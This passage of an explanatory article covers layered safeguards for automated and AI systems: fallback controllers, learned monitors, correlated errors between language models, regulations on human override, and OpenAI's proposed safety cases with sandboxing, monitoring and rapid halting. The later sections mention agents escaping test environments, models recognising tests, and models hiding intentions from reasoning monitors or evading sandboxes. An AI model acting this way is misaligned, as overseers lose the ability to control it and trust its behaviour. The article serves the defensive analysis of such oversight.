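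The main system still failed in 30 runs, even though the fallback activated in all of them. Of these failures, 21 involved dense traffic, and in 24 the car also broke its driving-safety limits. Tsai and Hariri conclude that weak recovery was a bigger problem than poor detection, although detection came late or not at all in nine cases. This points to a difficulty with guarding an AI. Engineers can thoroughly check a fallback that only slows down and stays in lane, but such a fallback can't rescue a car from every situation that a more capable controller may lead it into.

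### An AI as the backup or monitor

Engineers may want a learned backup or monitor because they can't write an adequate rule. They can calculate the last moment to brake before a wall, but they can't write a formula for whether a police officer's gesture means "stop" or "go round". A learned monitor might also recognise a fault from a pattern no operator would notice across hundreds of sensors.

A last-resort system has very few real emergencies to learn from. If a danger arises once every 100,000 hours, a million hours of recordings will contain about ten examples. A model that always predicted "no danger" would be right more than 99.99% of the time but useless. An AI version of Auto-GCAS that learned only from real recoveries would have had 11 examples after more than a decade.

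Engineers can add staged and simulated emergencies to the training data and give the rare examples extra weight. This helps with dangers they already understand. But the unusual cases that make people want a learned backup are also the ones most likely to be missing from the simulator. A hand-written rule can be wrong in such cases too, but engineers can read it and see what it would do.

Trust in the finished system is also harder to justify. Nobody can yet analyse a large neural network as thoroughly as a small program, so the case for trusting it depends much more on tests. Retraining the network can change responses that had been correct, so testing may have to start again.

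A learned monitor can still be worth adding if it can trigger an intervention but not block one. Suppose a simple rule triggers the brakes, and the monitor can also trigger them but can't stop the rule from doing so. The monitor may then cause false activations, but it won't make the system miss an emergency that the rule would have caught. If the monitor has to approve each intervention, the system will fail to act in every emergency the monitor doesn't recognize.

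### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A second copy of the same model is a poor backup, because an input that confuses one will usually confuse the other. A model from another company seems an obvious improvement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are, using the programs behind chatbots.

They used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the second covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. Two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree 33% of the time in the first collection and about 13% in the second, where most questions had more options. The actual rates were 60% and 42%.

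Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in the smaller collection, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. If each model was wrong on roughly 22% and their mistakes were independent, both would have been wrong on only about 5%. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

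After adjusting for other differences, models from the same developer agreed on their errors more often than models from different developers, by about two percentage points in the smaller collection and seven in the larger one. Accuracy mattered more in the smaller collection, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. The best models are therefore the most alike in their errors, which reduces the benefit of combining them.

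An AI monitor misses more errors when it tends to make the same ones as the AI it checks. Suppose an AI gets 30 of 100 four-option questions wrong, and a second AI, which would get 20 wrong, approves any answer that matches its own. If their errors were independent and each wrong answer were chosen at random, the monitor would approve only about two of the 30 wrong answers. But if the two AIs are both wrong on 15 questions, and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the monitor approves nine. It also rejects five correct answers because it got those questions wrong itself. In total it approves 74 answers, although the first AI got only 70 right.

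Kim and colleagues found the same kind of inflation when they used models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. They also had 20 models rate the fit between 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any of them. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since several employers may rightly turn down the same unsuitable applicant, but it also shows that adding more models can help little when their ratings are so alike.

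These figures probably overstate the problem in one respect. They compare the models' agreement with random choice, but some wrong answers tempt nearly everyone, including people. An exam's answer key may also contain mistakes. Two good models would then both give the true answer and be counted as making the same mistake, which could explain part of the increase with accuracy. The figures also come from exam questions, which are very different from emergencies. And they cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often one model fails when another does, which a designer needs to know about a backup.

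Two AI models are not necessarily independent just because they have different names. As with separately written programs, a check that works in a different way is safer. A pressure switch, or a rule that blocks every internet connection, does not share a language model's errors of interpretation. If both layers have to be AI models, their developers can at least test them on the same difficult cases and count how often both fail.

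### Rules on overriding and stopping AI

Regulators have focused on making sure people can overrule an AI. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published nonbinding guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. It advises operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to include failsafes, so that an AI can fail without disrupting critical work. It also warns that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. Under this advice, an AI might suggest a more efficient temperature for a furnace, but a conventional shutdown system would still cut the fuel.

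Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of trouble, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also make overseers aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

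The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Cars fall under vehicle legislation, and Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

A stop button is a weak safeguard if the danger develops within seconds or the system cannot stop safely. Article 14 does not require an automatic backup for such cases. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only as one way to make a system robust. A company could therefore satisfy the wording on human oversight and still depend on a supervisor who is unlikely to react in time.

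The first version of Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted text replaced this with a requirement for a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards, such as the framework from the US standards institute NIST. The original rule would have been clearer, but its value would have depended on whether the plant still had people who could run it by hand.

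### Layers of protection for AI agents

AI agents carry out long tasks on computers, often with little supervision, and may do things that nobody asked for. Several escaped their test environments in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed-off part of a computer system, is not enough by itself.

AI developers have begun to borrow the *safety case* from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea before deployment, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of *reinforcement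 learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

The proposal has three groups of safeguards, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* sets out:

- *Alignment training* should make harmful behaviour less likely in the first place. Developers would clean up training tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether models recognise that someone is testing them.
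- *Containment* should limit the damage if a model misbehaves anyway. Developers would strengthen the sandbox and the systems around it, and have other models attack them to find gaps.
- *Monitoring* should detect misbehaviour as it happens. An alert would go to a person on call, and the system would pause the run automatically before it could do harm.

In the terms used for industrial plants, alignment training lowers the number of demands, containment and monitoring are protection layers, and automatic pausing is the last-resort controller. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, the sandbox fails to contain one attempt in 100, and monitoring misses one in ten. If the layers failed independently, a dangerous attempt would get past both layers once in a million runs.

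The sandbox and monitor failures are unlikely to be independent, because a model clever enough to get out of the sandbox may also be better at avoiding the monitor. If it evaded the monitor in half of those cases, the combined failure would occur once in 200,000 runs, five times as often as if the failures were independent. Other shared causes are possible. A model that recognises tests could look well aligned during evaluation and also behave well whenever it expects a monitor to be watching. If the monitor is closely related to the model, both may misjudge the same action as harmless.

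Some of the proposed measures are meant to keep the layers separate. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If the automated graders that assign rewards in training also saw it, training could improve the model's scores while teaching it to hide such intentions from the monitors. The proposal therefore keeps the reasoning away from these graders. It also calls for storing records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter, which protects later investigations from accidents and tampering.

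OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-wide controls once the model has wider access. A safety case that was convincing for training may therefore be weak for release, when the strongest containment is gone. The September proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so it does not include a safety case for release.

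OpenAI also says that teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its containment. This is a kind of proof test, and the similarity between related models is useful here because they may well find the same gaps as the model in training. A more capable successor may find others, so OpenAI has to repeat the tests for each new generation.

The last layer has to be able to stop a model quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, not counting the time needed to notice a problem and make that decision. An agent can do a lot on a computer in 35 seconds, so containment still has to hold until the stop takes effect. The system is also designed to stop the models if it fails itself. This is sensible for training, where an unnecessary halt wastes time and money but rarely endangers anyone. It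 would need more thought for an agent that is running a water plant or is halfway through changing a hospital's records, because a sudden stop there could cause an accident.

For now, OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks that fully implementing it would greatly improve on current practice. Both judgements seem fair. The proposal identifies sensible layers, but a process engineer would also ask how often each one fails and how often they fail together. Developers could begin to answer these questions by planting harmless test misbehaviour in ordinary training runs, without telling the people on call, and publishing how much of it each layer missed.
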